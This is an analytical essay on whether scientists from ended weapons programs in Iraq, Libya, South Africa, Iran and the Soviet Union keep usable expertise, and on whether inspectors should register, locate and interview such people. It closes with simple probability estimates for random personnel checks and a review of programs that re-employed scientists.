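Inspectors who tracked Iraq's nuclear veterans would probably have raised a false alarm over a rail gun, which uses an electric current to fire a projectile at high speed. Sa'id, the former head of weapon design, began to develop one in early 1999. His deputy on the project had led the prewar work on magnetic separation. The project also involved a theoretician and a metallurgist from the old weapons group, and an engineer who had designed centrifuges.

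The equipment looked suspicious too. Sa'id's laboratories studied high-speed photography, flash X-rays and the effects of impacts on materials, all of which are useful for designing an implosion weapon. Sa'id bought some of the equipment through private contacts instead of the usual official channels. The project also aimed to train a new generation of physicists. An inspector with a list of former weapons scientists could easily have concluded that the design team had resumed work and was recruiting new members.

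The Iraq Survey Group found only tenuous signs of this. The project's papers and most of its staff described an anti-aircraft gun, and Saddam badly wanted to shoot down the foreign aircraft patrolling Iraqi airspace. The gun never came close to working as a weapon. Saddam's former science adviser thought the idea ridiculous and suspected somebody had invented the project to get funding. Sa'id applied for another job, probably in late 2002, and the investigators thought he was unlikely to have done so if he had been rebuilding the bomb program. But they accepted that the project had preserved useful skills.

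Even senior Iraqis drew the wrong conclusion from who was working with whom. The director of the Military Industrial Commission suspected a nuclear revival when the civilian agency ordered precision machine tools, partly because Sa'id was involved. He also believed the machines were more accurate than any his own companies had. The employees who had chosen the machines told investigators that they were cheap, poorly made and likely to break. Iraq had also declared the machines to the UN.

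American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. In their joint estimate of October 2002, they wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and cited its efforts to restore its cadre of weapons personnel as one sign. Most agencies relied more on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, which they took for centrifuge parts, so hardware evidence can mislead people too. But IAEA inspectors could investigate the tubes, and they reported before the war that Iraq had probably not bought them for centrifuges. There was no comparable way to check why a group of former colleagues had started working together again.

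Iraq is therefore a poor example of hardware inspections missing the main asset. The IAEA had looked mostly at buildings, equipment and materials, and it correctly found that Iraq had no practical means of producing fissile material. However, inspectors had exceptional powers and sanctions made it much harder for Iraq to buy what it needed, and an ordinary agreement might provide neither.

The inspectors also depended heavily on people for information. The wartime bombing missed the main centrifuge research site, at Rashdiya, and Iraq kept denying the site's importance after defectors identified it in 1991. Iraq told the truth about it only after Kamel's defection, when exposure was certain. Ubaydi's blueprints became known only after Saddam fell. A scientist who could have talked freely and left the country safely might have revealed such things years earlier. That is a good reason to give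 inspectors private interviews, whether or not they also track where every specialist works.

The Iraqi case cannot show how fast the scientists would have worked if Saddam had ordered them to start again. Sanctions were eroding by 2001, money was flowing into the military companies, and most senior officials expected the weapons programs to resume once sanctions ended. Veterans with Ubaydi's drawings would surely have made fewer mistakes than beginners. By Albright and Hamza's own estimates, though, they would still have been years from their first 10 kilograms of uranium, and would have had to buy key equipment abroad and build a plant while any inspectors still in the country looked for both.

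## What became of expertise in other programs that were ended or attacked?

Iraq lost its plants and kept most of its scientists, but other states' weapons programs left different combinations of equipment, records and people. Libya had crates of nuclear equipment and almost nobody who could use it. South Africa took its bombs apart, and its specialists found other work. Iran closed its organized weapons project in 2003 but kept the team and the files, and Israel later killed many of the scientists. The Soviet Union left behind tens of thousands of people who had worked on biological weapons. In each case it matters what equipment and people remained, whether the program revived or its skills spread, and how anyone found out.

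### Libya

In 1997 Libyan officials asked A.Q. Khan's smuggling network for help with their stalled attempt to build a bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, Libya lacked the technical expertise and factories that Khan's other customers, Iran and North Korea, already had. The network therefore set out to supply a complete enrichment plant. It sold Libya about $100 million worth of technology, including designs for a warhead.

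The plant was an extreme attempt at black-boxing. Engineers in South Africa spent about three years building a two-story system of pipes, pumps and valves to feed uranium gas to the centrifuges. They tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers so that the customer could open them in sequence and reassemble the system. The newspaper reports that it would have served 1,000 centrifuges, but the South African charge sheet, described in Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), gives the number as 5,832.

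The containers never left South Africa. In October 2003 Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi publicly gave up the program. The United States flew the most sensitive equipment and documents out of the country early in 2004. IAEA inspectors found that Libya had set up only small groups of centrifuges. Libyan officials told them that nobody in the country was competent to assess the warhead designs and that Libya would have had to ask the supplier for help.

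This supports Dennis's doubts about whether Libya could have used a ready-made weapons complex. Dennis adds that a supplier could easily sell such a customer slightly defective machines, or a foreign agency could sabotage them. But Libya's slow progress was partly the network's fault. The South Africans were also supposed to make the centrifuge rotors, but gave up because they could not get the right steel. Even a skilled Libyan team would have had to wait for those parts.

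Libya has not revived the program, even in the disorder that followed Gaddafi's fall in 2011. It had given up its equipment and already had few experts, so we cannot tell which lack mattered more. The case is more informative about verification, because an inspector who watched only Libya's nuclear specialists in 2002 would have seen little cause for alarm while the country was buying a plant that could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year.

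### South Africa

South Africa had six complete nuclear weapons and part of a seventh when President F.W. de Klerk ended the program. It dismantled them in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and did not admit building them until March 1993. By then program staff had destroyed most of the design documents.

The IAEA therefore had to verify a dismantling that had already happened. Its inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium it should have made, and compared the result with South Africa's declaration. They visited the former weapons buildings, checked the surviving records of the dismantling, and watched South Africa make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They also interviewed former staff to see whether their accounts matched the records. The agency found no sign that South Africa had kept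 any weapons components.

The interviews helped the inspectors reconstruct the program's history, but the IAEA had no authority to track where these people worked next because its agreement with South Africa covered nuclear material rather than people.

Three men who had worked in or for South Africa's enrichment program later worked for Khan's network. Johan Meyer worked in the program in the 1980s and later set up Tradefin, the engineering firm outside Johannesburg that built Libya's piping system. Gerhard Wisser ran Krisch Engineering, where Daniel Geiges was an engineer. The Mail & Guardian's *SA bid for secret nuclear trial questioned* (2007) reports that Wisser admitted supplying parts to the state's enrichment corporation. In a 1984 gun permit application, Wisser wrote that he often carried classified documents from the nuclear and arms industries.

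Official records confirm that two of them worked for the network. In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to seven charges in the Pretoria High Court. The National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007) lists making systems for the Libyan plant between 1999 and 2003, trying to export them, and making and exporting equipment for Pakistan's program in 1994 and 1995. According to a US embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *AQ Khan Trial*, Wisser also acknowledged cooperating with Khan. Expatica (2008) reported that Geiges also pleaded guilty and received a 13-year suspended sentence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for evidence.

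The evidence that Wisser had earlier worked for South Africa is his admission, his gun application, a sworn statement by the head of the country's counter-proliferation office, and the charge sheet. The prosecutors' summary of his conviction doesn't mention that work.

Experience seems to have helped the network. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer called the 18-inch stack "the beast", and Wisser lent him Geiges to refine them and help supervise the work. The documents alone seem, again, not to have been enough. However, South Africa had many sophisticated engineering firms, and a good one with no nuclear experience might have been able to do the work. The old program may have mattered more as a source of contacts, since Wisser already knew Meyer and the German middleman, Gotthard Lerch, from earlier business.

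None of the three appears to have designed or built a bomb, and the convictions concern enrichment equipment. Disarmament also doesn't explain the whole affair. The charge sheet alleges that Geiges asked Meyer to make part of an enrichment plant in the late 1980s, before South Africa gave up its weapons, and that Meyer later learned the customer was Pakistan.

Investigators found the South African branch by tracing a specialized lathe. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who managed the network's dealings with Libya, described those dealings at length to Malaysian police but left out South Africa. American investigators then found the lathe in Libya, and import and export records led them to Tradefin. When police raided the factory in September 2004, they found the 11 containers, trunks full of designs, and a videotape showing the inside of Khan's laboratory in Pakistan.

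Still, this may be the best historical argument for keeping track of people. According to Meyer's lawyer, the system stood in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. An inspector who visited former enrichment specialists at work in 2002 would have seen it. But the inspector's list would have had to include the owners of two private engineering firms and an engineer who worked for one of them. A list of the few hundred people who had built South Africa's bombs would probably have left out all three.

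### Iran keeps its team

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized nuclear weapons program, known as the Amad Plan, until 2003. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful. Much of the public evidence comes from files that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018, which Iran has dismissed as fabricated.

The files contain a written plan for keeping a cadre together, something investigators never found in Iraq. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* quotes memoranda from August and September 2003, when the project's leaders met for eight days to discuss how to shrink and hide the work without losing the ability to build a weapon. They decided to split the work into a covert part and an overt part that they could explain innocently. The physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi told the others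 that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease". Masoud Alimohammadi, another physicist, wanted to document everything the project had done. He said, "We should not lose quality staff."

Many of Iran's weapons scientists moved into universities, where they taught and published, while keeping ties to a defense ministry research organization called SPND. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated weapons work before the end of 2003 and some further work later, but found no credible sign of any after 2009. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel disagreed and said the scientists were making secret progress. If the American assessment was right, Iran kept a weapons team for over twenty years without ordering it to build a bomb.

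Iran also brought in expertise from abroad, though apparently before the halt. In November 2011 the IAEA described a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program and was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The agency did not name him, but press reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet explosives specialist. His official job was to help Iran make tiny industrial diamonds, and he also lectured on the physics of explosions. Danilenko told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist. That may well be true, but it does not contradict the IAEA's suspicion, which was that he had helped with explosives.

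Dennis thinks Iran might have developed the same technology without outside help, and nobody has shown how much time Danilenko saved. The IAEA was able to meet him, and he confirmed when he had been in Iran. It had much less success reaching specialists inside the country. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that Iran had told the agency about an explosives specialist named Asghar Hashemitabar but would not let anyone question him.

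### The killing of Iran's scientists

Hashemitabar was one of the scientists Israel killed in June 2025, during a 12-day war in which Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Six Iranian scientists had died in earlier attacks, mostly between 2010 and 2012. Israel killed many more in 2025, and many of their relatives died with them. A reporter in PBS's *Strike on Iran* visited the building where Tehranchi lived and found about six floors missing. He said the strike had also killed civilians. Residents told him they had not really known that Tehranchi had any link to the nuclear program.

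The institute counts 19 dead, but only the 11 on a list published by the Israeli military have a clear connection to weapons work. All 11 had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and nine had been in the Amad Plan. Their expertise covered explosives, computer simulation, test measurements and the part that starts the chain reaction. The institute found no evidence that the other eight had worked on weapons. One was Hashemitabar's wife, one designed antennas, and another was an AI specialist who may have died only because a nearby building exploded.

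The institute argues that the killings did serious damage. It writes that history shows knowledge "can be forgotten, lost, or suppressed", contrary to the common claim that it cannot be destroyed. In such a secretive program, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the Amad files and threatened other scientists with death if they worked on weapons. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said in a story carried by GDN Online that the loss of the group had set the program back "by quite a number of years".

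Iranian officials replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. In September 2026 an Iranian delegation told the IAEA's board that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities, according to *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. But the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill.

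Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is closer to the Iranian position on this point. In November 2025 he said Iran still had the knowledge and material to make "a few nuclear weapons" but would need time to rebuild its industry (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*, 2025). In March 2026, during a second war, he told an interviewer, "You can't unlearn what you've learned" (IANS, 2026). Days later he said only a nuclear war could eliminate the program (Washington Examiner, *Only nuclear war can destroy Iran's nuclear ambitions, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

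Both claims could be right, because Zarka was talking about a delay and Grossi about whether Iran could ever lose the knowledge altogether. The disagreement is over how long the delay is, and neither side has published a calculation. The institute has some reason to expect a long one, because six of the 11 were senior managers at SPND and experience of running such a project is hard to replace. But the 11 were 60 years old on average, and most had spent decades teaching. Their students are still there, and so are any other copies of the records that Alimohammadi wanted to collect. The institute accepts that Iran coped with the earlier killings in the long run. In 1998 its founder, David Albright, called Iraq's scientists the core asset of Iraq's program, and they turned out to be much less of a threat than he thought.

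The killings could still delay Iran more than a similar loss would have delayed Iraq, where weapon designers would have had to wait years for fissile material anyway. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. If Iran can recover the uranium, designing and making the weapon may take longer than preparing the material, and the loss of the veterans would then delay the whole project. If the uranium is out of reach under rubble, Iran has years to train replacements.

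### Iran since the first war

The second war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On March 12 Israel hit what its military called a nuclear development compound in Tehran, according to The Jerusalem Post. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) reports that more scientists died in this war, though it also counts academics from other fields. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reported that some of the survivors had gone into hiding.

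AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed to stop fighting in June. Later that month, Grossi said a signed memorandum provided for the IAEA to inspect Iran's nuclear sites, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin Ajans müfettişlerince denetleneceğini bildirdi*.

By mid-November the inspections of the bombed sites had not happened. According to a confidential IAEA report of November 13, described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the first war and could not verify what had become of the enriched uranium. Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy,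 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on November 19.

The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

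Nobody has produced public evidence that Iran is rebuilding. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that there was no sign of repairs at the damaged sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But his inspectors cannot go inside, and an effort to rebuild might well start somewhere else. Even if Iran has done nothing, the reason could be the loss of its scientists or plants, fear of another attack, or a political decision. We can therefore infer very little from the 18 months since the killings about whether they destroyed know-how.

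The killings have probably made it harder to verify people, because a government whose scientists have been killed in their homes has an obvious reason not to give anyone a list of the rest. This is true even though there is no evidence that Israel got the scientists' names from inspectors, and the United States had publicly sanctioned several of them years earlier. The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

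### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research. Foreign governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. Satellites could photograph the program's buildings, but many looked like ordinary pharmaceutical laboratories. Foreign governments learned how large the program was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

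Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former participants for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). One of the main cases is a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over production after the accident in Sverdlovsk. The plant had advantages a newcomer would lack, since it belonged to the same state, received the documents from Sverdlovsk, and had help from specialists who had worked on the weapon before. Getting the process to work there still took several years, until about 1987.

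Like the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos, the staff at Stepnogorsk included experienced people but still had to repeat much of the work, because equipment and local conditions were different and no individual knew the whole process. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames the way the Soviet Union organized the program. Secrecy kept institutes from talking to one another, so a team could struggle with a problem that another team had already solved. In Sims's terms, this was a shortage of transactional knowledge. It also means that some of the delay came from bad management, and a better-run program might have moved the work faster.

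After the Soviet Union broke up, the biological weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, lost its funding. Many of its specialists left for Russia or took other jobs, and the United States later paid to demolish the plant. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a capability like this depends on a working team and fades once the team breaks up, even though its members still know a great deal. Kazakhstan has not revived the program, but it did not want to, so the case does not show how far the former staff could have got.

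In Russia, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed and ordered it to stop. American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Those laboratories kept both their buildings and their staff. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program, which Russia denies. Without access, outsiders can't tell whether the program restarted or never completely stopped.

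Other governments feared that unpaid Soviet biologists would sell their skills abroad. According to press reports, Iranian recruiters approached some of them in the 1990s, and a few accepted jobs. Nobody has shown publicly that this gave Iran a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests why it might not have, since one or two specialists who join a foreign laboratory leave behind the colleagues and working conditions that made them effective. Western governments also paid many former weapons scientists to do civilian research at home, which makes it hard to know how many would otherwise have left.

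### The cases side by side

| Program | Equipment left | People left | Revival or spread | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, ended 2003 | Almost none, after the United States removed it | Few with the necessary skills | No revival | Intelligence on the supply network and a seized shipment |
| South Africa, ended about 1990 | Some industrial infrastructure, but no weapons | Nearly all | No revival, but three men from the enrichment side helped Khan's network | A lathe in Libya and trade records |
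| Iran, organized work halted 2003, attacked 2025 and 2026 | Badly damaged plants, and uranium that nobody can verify | Most until 2025, then fewer veterans but many of their students | Some work after 2003, and no public evidence of rebuilding since the attacks | Stolen files, intelligence and IAEA inspections |
| Soviet biological weapons, officially ended 1992 | None at Stepnogorsk, but military laboratories in Russia | Thousands, though many changed jobs or moved | None in Kazakhstan, disputed in Russia, and a few reported moves abroad | Defectors, after the 1979 accident had raised suspicion |

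Four cases picked for their differences cannot show how often ended programs revive. They are also all programs that outsiders know about, so the table would omit any state that put its old team back to work without outsiders noticing.

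## If expertise survives, does it follow that people should be verified?

Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and ship it abroad, but they can't measure or remove what an engineer knows. No test shows how much a centrifuge designer remembers, and the designer can pretend to have forgotten. Even if the specialists are the most valuable thing left of a weapons program, inspectors can only find out who they are, where they work and what they say.

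Information about where specialists work and what they do is useful if those things change when a government restarts its weapons program. They might well change, because a government that wants its old centrifuge team back has to move people or give them new work, possibly before it builds anything. But people also change jobs for ordinary reasons, and some of Iraq's weapons scientists came together again to work on a rail gun. The case for verifying people therefore depends on how often inspectors could tell a revived program from ordinary job changes, and on how much the checks would burden the specialists.

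### Names, workplaces and interviews

In November 2002, about four months before the invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors unusually strong powers over people. The inspectors worked for the IAEA and for UNMOVIC, the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) includes the resolution's full text.

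Paragraph 7 entitled the inspectors to the names of everyone "currently and formerly associated" with these programs and with their research, development and production sites. "Formerly" covered people who had retired or changed jobs. Including production sites covered the machinists and engineers whom Sims worried a list of top scientists would miss.

A register lists only the people a government is willing to name. Inspectors learn more by comparing it with old payrolls, publications and defectors' testimony, because the government then has to explain any missing names. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had named about 400 people from its biological, chemical and missile programs, while UN inspectors had known of more than 3,500 in the 1990s. Inspectors could see that the list was short because they had spent years collecting names, and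 in a country where they had not done so, it might have looked complete.

The resolution did not require Iraq to report where these people now worked. To check this, inspectors would have to visit specialists at their declared workplaces, look at the equipment and talk to colleagues. They might find several members of an old team working at the same address, which would be more worrying than the same number of people scattered around the country. They would be much less likely to catch a few theorists doing calculations at home in the evening.

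Paragraph 5 let inspectors interview anyone they chose in private, wherever and however they preferred, and keep Iraqi officials out of the room. They could also hold interviews abroad and help the interviewee's family travel. Paragraph 10 asked other governments to suggest people to interview. On paper, these terms addressed most of Albright and Hamza's 1998 complaints.

Private interviews could still be dangerous. Under a letter that the Council attached to the resolution and made binding, Iraqi officials would provide escorts to help inspectors reach interviewees. The government would therefore often know who had talked, even if not what they had said. Accepting a private interview might make a scientist look disloyal to Saddam, but refusing would look suspicious to the inspectors. Leaving the country would not protect any relatives who stayed behind.

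In an honest interview, inspectors can learn things that no site visit would show, such as who gave an order or where someone hid a file. They can also check people's accounts against each other and against the records, as they did in South Africa. They are less likely to learn much from people who have agreed on a story, especially if no records survive.

### How many people would inspectors have to check?

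The following illustration uses assumed numbers. Suppose a state has given inspectors a list of 1,000 former specialists and has secretly sent 50 of them, or 5 percent, back to weapons work. Inspectors choose people at random, visit each one, and always recognize a diverted specialist. If f is the share of listed specialists who have been diverted, a single check has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one diverted specialist is about

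1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 5% and n = 60, this comes to about 95 percent. The true chance is slightly higher because inspectors would not check the same person twice. Sixty checks is modest work for a list of 1,000 people. If the state had diverted only 20 people, or 2 percent, 60 checks would have a 70 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 149 to get back to 95 percent.

These results assume that the list is complete, but a government that meant to cheat would try to leave off the people doing weapons work. If it left off 40 of the 50, only 10 of the remaining 960 people would be doing weapons work, and 60 checks would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it left off all 50, inspectors would find none of them even if they checked everyone on the list.

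Convincing cover jobs have a similar effect. If each diverted specialist has a civilian job that fools inspectors four times out of five, the chance that a check exposes someone falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and 60 checks have a 45 percent chance of exposing at least one person. That figure is probably too high, because the formula treats the checks as independent. If all 50 people work at one laboratory with a believable purpose, inspectors who accept the explanation once will probably accept it every time.

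| Assumptions | Checks | Chance of finding at least one diverted specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent diverted, complete list, no cover jobs | 60 | 95% |
| 2 percent diverted, complete list, no cover jobs | 60 | 70% |
| 2 percent diverted, complete list, no cover jobs | 149 | 95% |
| 50 people diverted, but 40 of them missing from the list | 60 | 47% |
| 5 percent diverted, and cover jobs work four times in five | 60 | 45% |
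| 40 of the 50 missing from the list, and cover jobs for the other 10 | 60 | 12% |

Inspectors would also raise false alarms. Suppose they cannot locate 3 percent of the people who have done nothing wrong, because these people have moved, fallen ill or changed jobs without telling anyone. Inspectors would then have an 84 percent chance of failing to find at least one of the 60 people, even in a state that had diverted nobody.

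If inspectors acted only when at least four of the 60 were missing, they would wrongly suspect an honest state about 11 percent of the time. They would also overlook about 30 percent of states that had diverted 5 percent of their specialists, even if every diverted specialist had vanished from their declared job. It would be better to ask about each missing person and keep looking until that person is found, though this takes time and needs the state's help.

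### Who belongs on the list?

Western governments faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they tried to stop former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills. The main international effort was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which pays weapons scientists to do civilian research. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in March 1994.

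Estimates of how many people the center needed to reach differed widely. Glenn Schweitzer, its first director, recalls in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that the commonly accepted estimate in Washington in the early 1990s was about 500, made up of 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemists and biologists. He thought the right number was about 60,000. The lower estimate counted people who could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer argued that most countries seeking weapons already had leaders and wanted narrower specialists, above all engineers and technicians who had turned designs into working weapons.

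The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives numbers similar to Schweitzer's, with 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of weapons research in Russia and another 40,000 to 50,000 with useful knowledge. But these figures also came from Schweitzer's center, so they don't independently support his numbers.

Inspectors would have to choose between a short list that missed important people and a long one that was hard to check. If a state sent 50 people from a list of 60,000 back to weapons work, 60 random checks would have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To do better, they would have to concentrate on the people who mattered most, and they would need to know a lot about the old program to choose them.

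The American programs that paid former Soviet scientists mostly did not know which of them had weapons expertise. In The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Sharon Weiner of American University writes that Russia was reluctant to name its weapons scientists, mostly for national security reasons. Some programs asked people to describe their weapons experience on a checklist and made little effort to verify the answers. Others counted anyone old enough to have worked at a weapons institute in Soviet times. One program treated everyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential biological weapons scientist. Weiner estimates that at least half of the money went to people with no relevant skills.

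GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reached a similar conclusion about one of these programs, run by the US Department of Energy. It examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 scientists, and found that more than half of the scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 972 were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed to the Soviet programs.

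The programs included too many people because institutes could get more money by exaggerating their staff's experience. An inspector's register would probably miss some specialists, since they and their government would both have reasons to leave names off.

The department also had trouble establishing where people worked. It reported that its program had created 2,790 long-term private jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to count them in good faith. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs. Officials there told GAO that only 160 people had worked in them, mostly part-time, and that they could not account for any jobs at partner institutes. A government with something to hide would be much harder to check than these institutes, which were friendly and wanted the program to continue.

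### Did paying scientists keep them at home?

Re-employment is an alternative to watching people. Governments use it to make a return to weapons work less tempting to scientists. According to the ISTC *Fact Sheet*, more than 76,000 experts took part in ISTC projects and activities over 25 years, but this does not show whether any of them would otherwise have sold their skills.

The best evidence is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, found that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture that Deborah Ball gave on the survey, adds that Western grants seemed to make a difference. Among scientists who had received one, 12 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea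 to work, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. (About half the sample had received a grant, so these figures would average 18 or 19 percent rather than the reported 21, and the account does not explain the gap.)

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The survey supports this, but the programs did not award grants at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West, either of which would make Iran less attractive. The American government also paid for the survey to evaluate its own programs. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out many of the nuclear weapons specialists who had caused the most concern.

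Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to move than the others. This result complicates the case for keeping a register, because a list of former weapons scientists would show who had useful skills but not who was likely to sell them.

Schweitzer and Carrigan agree that the mass departure Western governments feared never happened, although the numbers are poor. Russia's statistics center admitted in the 1990s that it had very little data on scientists who emigrated. In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis based on published sources, Shalkovskyi (2002) concludes that Iran and Syria hired some Russian experts in chemical and biological weapons, but that the outflow was very limited.

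Police blocked one of the best-documented attempts to recruit weapons specialists. According to CNS's *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, a recruiter named Anatoliy Rubtsov began approaching missile specialists in the Russian city of Miass in February 1992. Rubtsov posed as a government official but was working for North Korea. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, at a time when a senior Russian scientist earned less than $50, according to Schweitzer. Ten recruits visited North Korea in August to check that the offer was real. Police stopped a group of 32 at a Moscow airport in October and another group in November, 64 people in all. Russia threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to hire Russian missile or nuclear scientists.

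The ISTC had not yet begun work, so its grants had nothing to do with this success. The method that worked was much closer to a check on whereabouts, but Russia's own police carried it out, and Russia wanted the scientists to stay. A government secretly rebuilding its program would not help foreign inspectors in this way. Even in Russia, the police check may not have been enough. Washington Post reporting carried in IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* suggests that designs from the same missile bureau later reached North Korea, though the evidence is partly circumstantial.

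Scientists can also pass on what they know without changing jobs. Weiner thinks the American programs paid too little attention to email and to what scientists presented at conferences in places like Iran. Schweitzer thought the most likely route was a short trip that the Russian government had approved. An inspector who checked where the scientist worked after such a trip would find no change.

Carrigan thinks Western governments focused on the wrong people. Countries that built nuclear weapons almost always used their own scientists, and many sent the first generation of those scientists abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. While Western governments were paying Russian scientists to stay at home, Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Grants to veteran weapons scientists,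 or a register of them, would not have affected those students.

Paying scientists to stay also does little to prevent reconstitution, and may make it easier. Officials at 10 Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the American money helped their institutes stay open and recruit and keep younger scientists. That was acceptable in Russia, which was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons. In a country that had promised to disarm, the same grants could keep an old team together and help it train successors.

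The host government can also end the arrangement. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the center, and ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* gives July 15, 2015, as the date the center's Moscow office closed. The center moved to Kazakhstan.

### Moving scientists abroad

Relocation deals with reconstitution more directly, because the government that might rebuild the program loses its specialists. Albright and Hamza's plan to resettle a few dozen Iraqi scientists still included checks on them. The scientists would promise not to work on weapons of mass destruction, and the host government or the IAEA would monitor them. But they would have agreed to this in exchange for resettlement, and could talk to inspectors without a minder in the room.

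The plan depended on protecting relatives who stayed behind. Albright and Hamza wanted UN inspectors to investigate any suspected retaliation and the Security Council to punish it. They thought many scientists would be willing to leave because Iraq had given most of them no choice about joining the weapons program. But a country may reasonably object to losing engineers it needs for civilian work, and an agreement requiring it to give them up would be hard to negotiate except after a war.

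After the 2003 invasion, American forces could have made such offers themselves, but they mostly pursued the scientists as suspects. In *Stop Hunting Iraqi Scientists and Start Recruiting Them* (2003), Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed an amnesty and civilian jobs for all except the top managers and those responsible for chemical attacks. He doubted that American intelligence agencies even knew who all the scientists were. The United States had also shut out the UN inspectors, who had worked with many of the scientists for years.

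Wolfsthal suggested that Iraq's chemical weapons experts could help rebuild its petrochemical industry. Jobs there would have given them a reason not to work for another country or for insurgents, but would have done little to prevent Iraq from making chemical weapons again. Duelfer found that a larger civilian chemical industry made that easier.

### Is it necessary, and is it fair?

For nuclear weapons, controlling materials may be enough, and even Albright and Hamza put fissile material first. Carrigan is right that skilled people can make more of it, but they need a plant that inspectors can look for. Checks on people would add more where there is less hardware to find, such as when a state has secretly bought its fissile material or wants biological weapons. But random checks would probably miss a biological program as small as the one Duelfer thought possible.

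Another objection is that expertise is lawful. Nobody breaks a treaty by knowing how to build a weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty encourages states to share nuclear knowledge for peaceful purposes. Supporters of personnel verification can answer that inspectors already check lawful things. The IAEA counts uranium at civilian power stations because a state could divert it, and a list of specialists would serve the same purpose without accusing anyone.

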